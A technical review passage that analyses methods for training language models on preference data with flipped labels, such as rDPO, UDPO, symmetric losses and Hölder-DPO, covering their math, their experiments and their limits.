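| Conservative DPO | 0.727 | 1.527 | 0.967 |
| rDPO | −1.373 | 3.627 | 0.127 |

Only rDPO's average matches the 0.127 that DPO would give on a clean label, so Chowdhury and colleagues call the other losses biased. That term is misleading for the mixture loss, because the result of training depends on where the loss has its minimum. With unlimited data, the mixture loss is lowest when the model's prediction, after the flip formula is applied, matches the recorded share. This happens at the true margin, so training with it gives the same 2.20 margin as rDPO for the 90% preference.

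In the gradient, ordinary DPO weights a label's pull on the margin by σ(−m). Conservative DPO subtracts ε from that weight, and rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.75 in the example. The weight of a correct label rises from 0.12 to 0.87, and that of a flipped label from 0.88 to 1.63. The average pull towards A is then 0.7 × 0.87 − 0.3 × 1.63 = 0.12, the same as for a clean label. Under ordinary DPO it is −0.18, so the flips are already reducing the margin.

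rDPO strengthens every label by the same amount, without finding or discounting individual flips. Correct labels gain more in total because there are more of them. Labels that strongly contradict the model's ranking still have the largest weight, which the Hölder-DPO paper later criticised.

### High variance and no lower limit

The rDPO loss is correct on average but varies widely around that average. Its standard deviation on one comparison is m√(ε(1 − ε))/(1 − 2ε). For a margin of m = 2, this is 0.75 at ε = 0.1, 2.3 at 0.3 and 9.9 at 0.45. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that dropping the division by 1 − 2ε keeps the variance bounded without moving the minimum. But dropping it also shrinks the useful part of the loss by a factor of 1 − 2ε, so the noise still grows relative to the signal as ε rises.

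The loss also has no minimum on a single label. At ε = 0.3 it is L(m) − 0.75m, which keeps falling as m grows, and the weight never drops below 0.75. Most preference datasets have one label per comparison, so a network that can memorise the labels can keep lowering its loss indefinitely by raising every recorded margin, including those of flipped labels. Memorising also lowers the ordinary DPO loss, but there the weights approach zero as the margins grow.

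Collecting several labels per comparison helps only partly, because the loss still has no minimum if the share favouring one answer exceeds 1 − ε. At a flip rate of 0.3, eight matching labels out of ten are enough to cross this threshold. When everyone truly prefers the same answer, at least eight of ten labels will agree 38% of the time. In such cases the mixture loss also keeps falling as the margin grows, but it levels off. At ε = 0.3 it stays between 0.36 and 1.20, so no single label can dominate.

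### What the error bound covers

For n labels and d parameters, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the learned parameters is of order

√(d/n) / (γβ(1 − 2ε)),

where γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the margins that the model can produce. Solving for n gives the familiar cost of 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. Setting ε = 0 gives a bound for ordinary DPO on clean labels, which they believe was the first.

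The result assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that labels flip uniformly at a known rate. It also requires a log-linear model, in which each answer's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. The answers in the dataset must come from the reference model and vary in every direction the features allow; otherwise the data could not determine some of the parameters. Given this coverage, a small error in the parameters also leads to only a small loss in average reward.

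Finally, the proof assumes a limit on the size of the parameters, which rules out the runaway margins described above. In practice, developers have to impose that limit themselves, for example by stopping training early.

For neural networks, the bound has an extra term that doesn't shrink with more labels. The guarantee of vanishing error therefore covers training the last layer of a language model on fixed features, but not the whole network. The constants are also large. If β times the largest possible score is 1, γ can be as small as 0.018, which multiplies the bound by 57. Like Im and Li's theorem, the bound is more useful for showing how the error scales than for estimating how many labels are needed.

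### The film-review and dialogue experiments

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on IMDb film reviews. The task was to continue a review from its first 20 tokens with positive sentiment, and GPT-2-large generated the continuations. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward and labelled pairs of continuations. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward, flipped each label with probability 0.4 and trained on 10,000 of these pairs.

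| Method | Mean reward after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |
| SLiC | 0.90 |
| rDPO | 0.99 |

At this flip rate only a fifth of the signal remains, yet rDPO matched training on clean labels. The spread of scores suggests that ordinary DPO's model still wrote a clearly negative review about one time in eight. With a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, the ordinary loss gave a score of 0.78, the conservative loss 0.87 and the corrected loss 0.94. Label smoothing hurt DPO but helped the reward model, perhaps because it limits memorisation and the policy can still learn from smaller differences in reward.

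This task suits rDPO unusually well. The experimenters injected the flips themselves, so they knew the flip rate. Every pair had a clear winner, so a margin could hardly be too large. Training ran for only about 1.6 epochs, which left little opportunity to memorise the data.

They also trained on HH without adding flips. They didn't know the flip rate, so they tried assumed rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and kept 0.1, which gave the best ranking of held-out pairs. With GPT-2-large, DPO improved the starting model's win rate against HH's preferred answers by 22.2%, conservative DPO by 18.3% and rDPO by 24.3%. With Llama 2 7B and GPT-4 as the judge, the improvements were 45.8% for DPO, 39.2% for conservative DPO and 51.2% for rDPO.

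These leads are modest and have no error bars. The flip rate was tuned only for rDPO, and conservative DPO used the value that worked best for rDPO. The small models and the choice of judges also make the experiment dated. It was reasonable evidence in 2024 that the correction could help on real labels, but it doesn't show how much the correction helps now.

### If the assumed rate is wrong

Suppose the true flip rate is ε and the developer enters ε′. Repeating the averaging gives an expected loss of

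[(1 − ε − ε′)L(m) + (ε − ε′)L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε′).

The two coefficients add up to one. If ε′ is too low, both are positive, and the result is the same as ordinary DPO with a smaller flip rate of (ε − ε′)/(1 − 2ε′). Assuming a flip rate of 0.2 when the true rate is 0.3 leaves an effective rate of 0.17, so even a poor underestimate is better than no correction.

If ε′ is too high, the coefficient of L(−m) turns negative. Training then pushes the model to be more certain than people are, and the loss on clear comparisons has no lower bound, even with unlimited data. The table shows the margins rDPO would learn for two preferences at a true flip rate of 0.3.

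| Assumed rate ε′ | People prefer A 90% of the time | People prefer A 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 (correct) | 2.20 | 0.41 |
| 0.33 | 3.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | no limit | 0.85 |

Underestimating the flip rate by ten points roughly halves the margin on the 90% preference, while overestimating it by four points removes the limit on the margin. If the rate is uncertain, a low estimate is safer.

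If the true flip rate is below one half, assuming a wrong rate that is also below one half never changes which answer the model prefers. If the true rate is above one half, the model learns the preferences backwards, and the correction pushes the margins further in the wrong direction. At a true rate of 0.6, for example, ordinary DPO gives the 90% preference a margin of −0.32, while rDPO with an assumed rate of 0.3 gives it −0.85.

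The correction also works for flip rates above one half, provided ε′ is correct. At ε′ = ε = 0.7, dividing by the negative number 1 − 2ε′ reverses every label, so the model learns the true preference. But because of the sign ambiguity, we can't tell from the labels whether the flip rate is 0.7 or 0.3, and entering 0.7 when it is 0.3 reverses a usable dataset.

### Can validation labels supply the rate?

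Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning the flip rate by cross-validation, which means training with several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out labels. Those labels normally come from the same annotators, so they contain flips too.

This matters less if the aim is to pick the most accurate model. Diochnos's formula implies that uniform flips at a rate below one half shrink the differences between models' scores, but the best model still scores highest, given enough labels. At ε = 0.4, models with true accuracies of 70% and 75% agree with the labels 54% and 55% of the time. With 1,000 held-out labels, each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is larger than the gap between them. If the flip rate is above one half, choosing the model that agrees most often with the labels picks the worst one.

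But the assumed flip rate that gives the best accuracy isn't an estimate of the true rate. Accuracy depends only on which answer the model prefers, and with unlimited data every assumed rate below one half gives the same preferences. Any differences in accuracy come from side effects, such as changes in the size of the updates and in how much the model memorises. The 0.1 chosen for HH was also the lowest value tried, so it shouldn't count as evidence that 10% of HH's labels are flipped.

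Using a validation loss instead of accuracy doesn't solve the problem of choosing a flip rate. The ordinary DPO loss rewards predicting the recorded labels, including the flipped ones, so it favours training without correction. With the rDPO loss, a higher assumed rate gives a lower loss for any model with a positive average margin on the held-out labels, so comparing losses would select the highest candidate rate. A few hundred carefully checked labels would be more useful because they could show the approximate flip rate and whether it is above or below one half.

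### Losses that don't need the rate

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, avoid the problem by changing the loss. They call a loss ℓ symmetric if ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) is the same constant K for every margin. With uniform flips, the average loss is then

(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) + εK.

Flips scale down the loss and add a constant, but neither changes which model has the lowest loss as long as the flip rate is below one half. Finding that model therefore doesn't require knowing the rate.

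The sigmoid loss, σ(−m), is symmetric because σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1. It weights each label by σ(m)σ(−m), so at a learned margin of 3, a correct label and a flipped one both get a weight of 0.045, compared with 0.05 and 0.95 under ordinary DPO. Two earlier preference-training methods use related losses. ROPO's loss includes the sigmoid loss as one part, and Dr. DPO at its default setting minimises −log(1 − L), where L is the average sigmoid loss.

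As with that part of ROPO's loss, the drawback is that the model doesn't learn how strong a preference is. The details come from the paper's 2025 preprint, *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, which proves that the learned reward still ranks every pair of answers correctly. It also proves that a model trained on any correctly ordered reward earns more true reward on average than the reference model.

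This guarantee assumes unlimited data, exact minimisation of the loss and flips that don't depend on the content of the comparison. Under those conditions, ordinary DPO also ranks every pair correctly, because uniform flips below one half only shrink its margins. A symmetric loss is instead useful when a model is too limited to fit every preference, or when the dataset is finite and a network can memorise it.

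Nishimori and colleagues also allow the flip rate to depend on whether the first or second answer is truly better, and argue that this amounts to uniform flips at the average rate. That is right for an annotator who tends to pick whichever answer appears first, if the order is random. But it fails for their motivating example, an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers regardless of quality, because a network can recognise GPT-4's style. Suppose people truly prefer the GPT-4 answer in a pair 30% of the time, and the annotator reverses 40% of the judgements against it. The annotator then records a preference for GPT-4 with probability 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.58, and no symmetric loss can recover the true preference from those labels.

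Their first test used pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with the higher digit as the better answer. They drew 10,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry model, flipped some of them and trained for 100 passes over the data.

| Loss | 0% flipped | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (logistic) | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |

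(The ramp loss is also symmetric. It falls linearly between margins of −1 and 1 and is flat outside that range.) With so many passes over the data, a network can easily memorise flipped labels, which probably explains why the ordinary loss did so badly at a 20% flip rate.

The gains were smaller with a language model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 20,000 comparisons for one pass and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with reference answers, averaging over ten random seeds. With 40% injected flips, the sigmoid loss scored 82.1% to DPO's 79.6% on HH, and 60.7% to 55.5% on UltraFeedback, while the ramp loss had no real lead on HH. The abstract of the 2026 version is fair in claiming only "competitive or higher performance" than existing robust methods when noise is high.

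In the same tests, rDPO received the true injected rate and still did no better than DPO, with 79.7% on HH and 55.2% on UltraFeedback at 40% flips. This is a serious failure to replicate unless the tests used the wrong loss. The appendix prints the rDPO loss with a plus sign where the minus should be, which makes it conservative DPO multiplied by a constant, and rDPO's scores were close to conservative DPO's. But the appendix may not match the code. It also prints conservative DPO with its two weights swapped, which would train the model to prefer the recorded loser. Conservative DPO won 84.3% of its comparisons without injected flips, which is unlikely for a model trained that way.

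*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) also gives the conservative DPO loss as the formula for rDPO. Because one loss enlarges margins and the other shrinks them, it's worth checking the sign in the formula before relying on any published comparison.

### The mixture loss returns as UDPO

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, start from the margin that DPO learns on flipped labels, work out the true margin from it, and rewrite the loss in terms of the true one. The result, which they call UDPO, is

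−log[(exp(m) + a) / (exp(m) + 1)], where a = ε/(1 − ε).

This is the mixture loss minus a constant, so it is one of the losses that Chowdhury and colleagues rejected as biased. Both papers are right by their own definitions. Chowdhury and colleagues require the average loss to equal the clean loss, while Wang and colleagues require only that the minimum be in the right place. The 2026 paper uses the same formula for reward models.

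In practice, UDPO's main advantage over rDPO is that it gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict the model. At a margin of −5 and ε = 0.3, such a label has a weight of 0.99 under DPO, 1.74 under rDPO and 0.01 under UDPO. UDPO's weight peaks at 0.21, for pairs with a margin near zero. This protects the model from flipped labels when it is right, but when it has learned something wrong, the labels that could correct it also tend to have little effect.

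Wang and colleagues also prove that UDPO still reaches the correct solution if the assumed rate is too high, and they recommend a high setting when the rate is unknown. The proof assumes that every true preference is certain, so that 100% of people would pick the better answer. The correct margin is then infinite, so a correction that overshoots does no harm, though it can with real preferences. UDPO has the same minimum as rDPO, so the margins in the table of wrong rates apply to it too, including the 90% preference whose margin has no limit at an assumed rate of 0.4. Wang and colleagues claim that rDPO lacks this tolerance, but under their assumption its expected loss is also minimised by an infinite margin. The difference is that UDPO's updates shrink as margins grow, while rDPO's don't.

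They tested the methods on HH's helpfulness data and on summaries of Reddit posts, training for three passes. GPT-5 compared each model's answers with those of the starting model on 1,000 prompts. These are the win rates for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Method | HH, no injected flips | HH, 40% injected | Summaries, no injected flips | Summaries, 40% injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 56.1% |
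| Conservative DPO | 85.3% | 70.9% | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| IPO | 85.6% | 80.0% | 86.5% | 69.3% |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2% | 81.6% | 86.8% | 82.9% |
| rDPO | 88.0% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 77.3% |
| UDPO | 90.8% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 77.2% |

rDPO clearly works here, losing 3.6 points on HH with 40% injected flips while DPO lost 15.6. Conservative DPO again gave almost no protection. UDPO and rDPO were too close to separate at 40% with this model, but with Qwen-3-1.7B, UDPO led rDPO by 73.0% to 68.1% on HH and by 71.3% to 70.2% on the summaries.

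Some of the improvement must come from something other than correcting flips. On the summaries, rDPO, UDPO and IPO all beat DPO by about 14 points before the researchers injected any flips, and IPO doesn't model flips. The researchers tuned a setting for rDPO, Dr. DPO and UDPO but kept β fixed at 0.5 on the summaries, which may have kept DPO too close to its starting point. The values they tried for UDPO correspond to assumed flip rates of 29%, 38% and 44%, even for the labels without injected flips. Assuming rates that high inflates the margins, much as a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point. A comparison with DPO at several values of β would show how much of the lead remains.

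Three people also compared answers to 100 HH prompts, using the Qwen models trained with 40% injected flips. They preferred UDPO's answers to the starting model's 67.6% of the time, and DPO's 62.6% of the time. With GPT-5 as the judge, the rates on the same prompts were 71% and 62%, so UDPO's rate was five points higher than DPO's with human judges and nine points higher with GPT-5.

The reward-model version did well in a more direct test. The starting model wrote 20 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked one to compare with the starting model's default answer. With Qwen on HH and 40% injected flips, the ordinary reward model's picks won only 43.9% of the time, so using it was worse than keeping the default answer. The rDPO-style correction raised the win rate to 52.1%, and the mixture loss raised it to 58.2%. Language models trained with reinforcement learning against the ordinary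 reward model had a win rate of 48.5%, compared with 56.5% for those trained against the mixture-loss reward model.

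## Hölder-DPO: estimating the flip rate without clean labels

rDPO needs to know the flip rate, and held-out labels from the same annotators can't supply it because they contain flips too. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, proposed a way to estimate the rate from the flipped labels alone. Their loss, Hölder-DPO, gives almost no weight to labels that strongly contradict the model. After training, a formula turns the model's probabilities into an estimated flip rate, and the method marks the least likely labels as flips.

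The estimated flip rate was nearly exact on data where one answer is clearly better than the other. On close comparisons, the method counts genuine minority preferences as flips, so its estimate of about 0.25 for HH isn't a reliable measure of how often labels are mistaken.

### How far can one flip move a model?

If ten people report their heights and one types 1,700 cm instead of 170, the mean rises by 153 cm, and a bigger typo would raise it further. The median moves only a little, and a bigger typo would not move it further. Some estimators give the typo no weight once it is large enough. Statisticians call these estimators redescending because an error's influence rises with its size at first, then falls back to zero.

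The influence function measures this effect. Let θ(ε) be the parameters that training finds when a share ε of the labels are flipped. The influence is the rate at which θ(ε) changes as ε rises from zero, so a small share of flips moves the parameters by about ε times the influence. Fujisawa and colleagues show that, for DPO and its variants, the influence is the average gradient of the flipped labels at the correctly trained model, multiplied by the inverse of the clean loss's curvature. The curvature doesn't depend on the flips, so they affect the influence only through their gradient at a model that has already learned the right preferences.

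A loss is redescending in their sense if this pull falls to zero as the true reward of the recorded loser rises without limit. The table shows the weight of one label in the gradient, assuming a flip rate of 0.3 for conservative DPO and rDPO and the default setting for Hölder-DPO.

| Margin in favour of the recorded winner | DPO | Conservative DPO | rDPO | Hölder-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.25 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
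| 1 | 0.27 | −0.03 | 1.02 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.38 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 1.48 | 0.23 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 1.70 | 0.01 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 1.74 | 0.0003 |

As the margin falls towards minus infinity, the weight approaches 1 under DPO, 0.7 under conservative DPO and 1.75 under rDPO. All three therefore give the most weight to a flipped label on the most obvious comparison. IPO is worse because its weight keeps growing as the margin falls.

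The paper also concludes that Dr. DPO is not redescending, but the proof contains an error. Dr. DPO multiplies each label's DPO weight by σ(margin)^(1/β′) divided by its average over the training labels. The proof averages over only the flipped labels. If every flip is extremely implausible, that average shrinks along with the numerator, and the ratio stays near one. The actual average includes the correct labels and stays well above zero, so the weight of an extreme flip falls to zero. Dr. DPO is therefore redescending, as are the sigmoid loss and UDPO.

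The redescending property is also a limited guarantee. The influence function describes the effect of the first few flips added to a clean dataset, and the error of that approximation grows with ε², so it doesn't by itself show that a method can cope with a flip rate of 0.4. The property also doesn't cover flips on close comparisons, which keep a substantial weight under every loss in the table.

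### A loss that ignores implausible labels

Ordinary DPO minimises the KL divergence between the recorded labels and the model's probabilities. Hölder-DPO uses the density power divergence instead, a member of a wider family called Hölder divergences. With m for the margin in favour of the recorded winner, the loss for one label is

L(m) = −(1 + γ)σ(m)^γ + γσ(m)^(1+γ),

where γ controls how strongly the loss discounts implausible labels. Fujisawa and colleagues use γ = 2 by default.

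Here σ(m) is the label's likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. In the theoretical version of the loss, Hölder-DPO multiplies each label's DPO weight by σ(m)^γ. A flipped label with a margin of −3 has a likelihood of 0.047, so with γ = 2 it keeps about one 450th of its DPO weight. The loss used in practice approximates one term of the divergence, which adds a further factor of σ(−m) and a constant. The extra factor hardly affects implausible labels, but it reduces the weight of labels that the model already predicts well.

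At two values of γ, the practical loss matches a known type of loss. At γ = 1 it equals (1 − σ(m))² − 1, which is the squared error of a probability forecast, shifted by a constant. With unlimited data, this loss makes the model predict the recorded share of labels, flips included, just as ordinary DPO does. At γ = 2 it satisfies L(m) + L(−m) = −1, which makes it one of the symmetric losses that Nishimori and colleagues studied. Uniform flips at any rate below one half then don't change the best model.

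The symmetry is a sounder reason than the influence function to expect Hölder-DPO to work at high flip rates. But as is usual with symmetric losses, margins keep growing, so the model doesn't learn how strong a preference is. This matters for the flip rate estimate, which depends on the size of the likelihoods.

### From likelihoods to a flip rate

The estimator adapts an idea from *Robust Estimation under Heavy Contamination using Enlarged Models* (Kanamori and Fujisawa, 2013), which fits a distribution to data containing outliers and also estimates what share of the data are outliers. The method multiplies the model's probabilities by a scale ξ, which is fitted along with the model and capped at one. If 30% of the data lie where the clean distribution has almost no probability, the rest looks like the clean distribution shrunk to 70% of its height. The best fit then has ξ near 0.7, and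 1 − ξ estimates the share of outliers.

In one example, they drew 50 points around the origin of a plane and replaced 20% of them with points scattered widely around (10, 10). An ordinary fit put the centre at (2.70, 1.86). The robust fit put it at (0.05, 0.11) and estimated that 19.8% of the points were outliers. In a regression example with about 30% outliers, the estimate was 26.5%.

Fujisawa and colleagues apply the same reasoning to preference labels, with flips as the outliers. The scale plays no part in their training code. They first train the model with the loss above and then calculate ξ from the likelihoods of all the training labels. Their first formula was the mean of σ^γ divided by the mean of σ^(1+γ). That ratio can never be below one, because no likelihood exceeds one, so it could never report any flips. They therefore multiply it by the mean likelihood:

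ξ = mean(σ) × mean(σ^γ) / mean(σ^(1+γ)), and estimated flip rate = 1 − ξ.

(The paper prints the final estimate as the smaller of zero and 1 − ξ, which must be a misprint for the larger.)

The formula can be read as a ratio of two averages. The numerator is the plain average of the likelihoods. The denominator is their weighted average, with weights proportional to σ^γ, so implausible labels barely count. Suppose 30 of 100 labels are flips, and the model gives every correct label a likelihood of 1 and every flip a likelihood of 0. The plain average is 0.7 and the weighted average is 1, so the ratio is 0.7 and the estimated flip rate is 0.3, which matches the true rate. The method then sorts the labels by likelihood and marks the lowest 30 as flips.

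The estimate measures how unequal the likelihoods are, so an unconfident model underestimates the flip rate. At the start of training, every likelihood is one half, so both averages are equal and the estimate is zero whatever the true rate. If the model has learned every preference but gives correct labels a likelihood of only 0.8 and flipped labels 0.2, a true rate of 0.3 produces an estimate of 0.21. A larger γ also raises the estimate, even when the model and the data stay the same, because it raises the weighted average.

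### Close calls can look like flips

The derivation relies on the paper's tail contamination assumption, that the average of σ^γ over flipped labels is close to zero under the true model. The true model would therefore have to give nearly every flipped label a very low probability.

This is reasonable when 99% of people prefer the same answer, but it fails when preferences are more evenly split. If 60% of people prefer A, the true model gives a label for B a likelihood of 0.4, whether the label is a flip or the annotator's real preference. With γ = 2, the average of σ^γ is 0.24 for flipped labels and 0.28 for correct ones, so neither kind lies in the tail.

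The next table applies the formula, at γ = 2, to imaginary datasets in which every comparison has the same true preference. In the middle two columns, the model has learned that preference exactly. In the last column, training has continued until the margins are very large.

| People who truly prefer A | Estimate with no flips | Estimate with 30% flips | Estimate with no flips and very large margins |
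|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.40 |

The formula works well in the first row. With a 75% preference, it gives an estimate of 15% when there are no flips, and with a 60% preference, its estimates for a clean dataset and one with 30% flips are almost the same. Longer training tends to move the estimate towards the share of people who chose the less popular answer, shown in the last column, because larger margins keep lowering the loss. In the simulation described earlier, where a third of the labels favoured the worse answer without any flips, the estimated flip rate from a confident and perfectly accurate model would be about a third.

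The approximation causes part of the problem. When Kanamori and Fujisawa apply their method to regression, the term with the power 1 + γ covers every value the outcome could have taken. Here, it would also include the label the annotator didn't choose. With both labels included, a model that matches the true preferences gets ξ = 1 on a dataset without flips, however close the comparisons are.

But the fuller version has a different problem, which is that training might never find the true preferences. Suppose people prefer A 90% of the time and flips reduce the recorded share to 66%. A model that predicts 66% with ξ = 1 fits the records perfectly, so a flexible model has no reason to choose a smaller scale. In the plane, outliers can land somewhere that the clean data never reach. A preference label has only two values, and a flip always lands on a value that honest labels also take. Any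 estimate of the rate therefore needs further assumptions about the preferences. (Okabe and colleagues instead build an explicit model of flips into their estimator.)

A better method can't identify individual flips on close calls either. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculate the lowest possible error for someone who knows the true preferences and sees one label per comparison. If a flip and a correct label are equally likely beforehand, the error is 1/(1 + exp|d|), where d is the true margin. The error is 10% when 90% of people share the preference and 40% when 60% do. Reliably finding every flip in a dataset of n labels requires margins of the order of log n. For 10,000 labels, log n is 9.2, which corresponds to a preference shared by 99.99% of people.

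Lower flip rates make it even harder to tell flips from honest choices when the preference is close. At a flip rate of 25%, a label that contradicts a 90% preference is three times as likely to be a flip as an honest choice. But a label that contradicts a 60% preference is twice as likely to be honest, so deleting such labels mostly removes good data. Cho and colleagues argue that some pairs carry no useful preference and shouldn't push the model in either direction, but Hölder-DPO's final step classifies every label as correct or flipped.

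### Tests with injected flips

Fujisawa and colleagues began with the film-review task that Chowdhury and colleagues had used for rDPO, again with GPT-2 Large and 10,000 pairs that each had a clear winner. They flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels, trained for three passes, and repeated each setting ten times.

Hölder-DPO earned the highest average reward at every flip rate, and its reward dropped only slightly as the rate rose. It also kept improving after the other methods had stopped. Its estimate of the flip rate was accurate up to 0.2 but then levelled off. The researchers attribute the levelling off to the model getting slightly worse as the flip rate rises, which fits the formula's tendency to underestimate the rate when a model is less confident.

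They also varied γ at a true flip rate of 0.4. The last two columns follow from their results.

| γ | Estimated flip rate | Marked labels that were flips | Flips that the method marked | Flip rate after removing marked labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 64% | 40% | 32% |
| 2 | 0.24 | 93% | 55% | 24% |
| 4 | 0.31 | 89% | 69% | 18% |
| 6 | 0.41 | 83% | 86% | 10% |
| 8 | 0.44 | 79% | 86% | 10% |

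The default setting missed nearly half of the flips. At γ = 6 the estimate was almost right, but partly by luck, because the flips it missed and the correct labels it wrongly marked nearly cancelled out. Raising γ from 6 to 8 caught almost no more flips and wrongly marked more correct labels. Nobody could have picked 6 from these results without knowing the true rate. The choice of γ mattered less for the text, since the average reward stayed between 0.94 and 0.96 for every γ from 2 to 8. It was 0.90 at γ = 1, where the loss fits the recorded shares, flips included.

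The second test used Golden HH, a curated version of HH with 42,500 training comparisons in which GPT-4's answers replace low-quality ones. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-2 with flip rates from zero to 0.4. The estimated rates were nearly exact for both models with γ = 2, the setting that had failed on the film reviews. Almost all the marked labels were flips.

Golden HH is nearly ideal for this method. The preferred answer in each pair comes from GPT-4 and the other from a much weaker model, so the comparisons are rarely close. A network can also recognise GPT-4's style without judging the content. Either way, flipped labels get very low likelihoods, as the tail assumption requires. The result shows that the estimator works when the assumption holds, but it is weak evidence about datasets where the two answers come from similar models.

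Hölder-DPO also had the highest win rate against Golden HH's preferred answers. Phi-2 trained with it won slightly more than 50% of the time, which no other combination of model and method did. The paper calls the judge GPT-4, but it was GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, so slight differences in win rate deserve some caution.

For larger models, the researchers used OASST1, a dataset of 18,000 messages in 35 languages, with 40% of the training labels flipped. The table gives win rates.

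| Method | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

Hölder-DPO beat DPO by about five points, and Dr. DPO, the other redescending method, came second. rDPO did no better than DPO, as in Nishimori and colleagues' tests. These figures support Hölder-DPO as a training loss, but they don't test its estimate of the flip rate.

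Detecting flips is harder on less clear-cut data. Luo and colleagues tested their own method, which, like Hölder-DPO, relies on conflicts between the label and the model's margin. It gives each label a reliability weight and lowers the weight when the model contradicts the label. In simulations where flips occurred only on obvious comparisons, the method marked 95% of the flips, and 91% of the labels it marked were flips. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on UltraFeedback with 10% to 30% injected flips, the method marked only about 30% of the flips, and at most half of the labels it marked were injected flips. Some of the others may have been errors already in the dataset.

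### What does an estimate of 0.25 mean for HH?

Fujisawa and colleagues then trained Phi-2 on the original HH data without injecting any flips. The estimated flip rate was about 0.25, the highest of the three datasets they examined. They interpret this as consistent with earlier reports of substantial noise in HH.

Like Wang and colleagues' figure of 25%, the estimate measures conflict between HH's labels and models trained on them. Because the two methods can share a bias, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be.

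The method would also report a flip rate of 0.25 if nobody made a mistake but 75% of people preferred one answer in every comparison and the model became very confident. Like the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowd workers, the estimate can't separate mistakes from differences in opinion.

The true rate could equally be higher than 0.25. On the film reviews, the estimate at the default setting was 0.24 when the true rate was 0.4. On Golden HH, the default setting gave nearly correct estimates at every rate. HH's comparisons are closer than Golden HH's and come from a different task than the film reviews, so we can't use either test to correct the HH estimate.

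Two of the labels that the method removed show another problem. In one conversation, a user asks how to take cocaine at a party, and in the other, where to hide a camera or tracker among someone's belongings. In each case both answers comply, and the recorded loser is slightly more informative. Fujisawa and colleagues argue that the more informative answer should have won on helpfulness, so they treat these labels as flips.

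But HH also contains harmlessness comparisons, in which the more harmful answer should lose. If the losing answer gives better advice on spying, the label is probably correct by that standard. Most of HH is about helpfulness, though, and a model that has learned mainly to prefer informative answers will give such labels a low likelihood, so the method will mark them as mistakes. A single flip rate can't describe this conflict, which comes from mixing two criteria in one dataset.

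Removing the marked labels improved the win rate of every method tested. DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the cleaned data even beat Hölder-DPO trained on the original data. These gains don't show that the removed labels were flips, because pairs with two bad answers are poor training data whichever answer won. Yeh and Li found that discarding data from HH can help even when the selection ignores the labels.

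A more direct check would be to have people relabel random samples of the marked and unmarked labels, using the original task's criterion. The marked sample would show how many marked labels are mistakes, and the unmarked sample would show how many mistakes the method missed.

### When the model is confidently wrong

Like UDPO, Hölder-DPO gives little weight to the labels that could correct a model's mistakes. If the model wrongly favours B over A by a margin of 3, a correct label for A has a weight of only 0.01 at γ = 2, so the error can persist for a long time. After training, the correct label has a very low likelihood, so the method marks it as a flip. Removing it and training again would leave even less evidence against the error.

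Larger values of γ make this worse. Suppose people truly prefer A to B 90% of the time and the flip rate is 0.4, so that 58% of the recorded labels favour A. At γ = 2, training on this comparison always pushes the model towards A on average, although very weakly when the model strongly favours B. At γ = 6, it does so only if the model favours B by a margin of less than about 0.08. Past that point, the labels for B have so much more weight that training pushes the model further towards B, against the majority of the labels. Every margin starts at zero, but training on other comparisons can push it past such a small threshold early on. The settings that gave the best rate estimates on the film reviews are therefore also the most likely to entrench an early error.

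The method can't resolve the sign ambiguity either, and Fujisawa and colleagues assume that the flip rate is below 50%. If 70% of the labels on clear comparisons were flipped, the method would estimate a flip rate of 30% and mark the correct labels for removal.

Fujisawa and colleagues also acknowledge that their method treats majority opinion as truth and minority opinions as noise. They consider this acceptable for tasks such as reducing toxic text, where people largely share a standard, but inappropriate for forming opinions or deliberating.

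Luo and colleagues prove that their method can recover clear-cut flips even when a fixed share of the labels is wrong, provided that the first model already points in nearly the right direction. Ordinary DPO produces such a model when the flips are unrelated to the content of the comparisons and the data are symmetric. If the flips depend on the content, even a minority of them can point the first model in the wrong direction, and the labels it contradicts may be the correct ones.

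## Materials scientists: separating mistakes from a shared opinion

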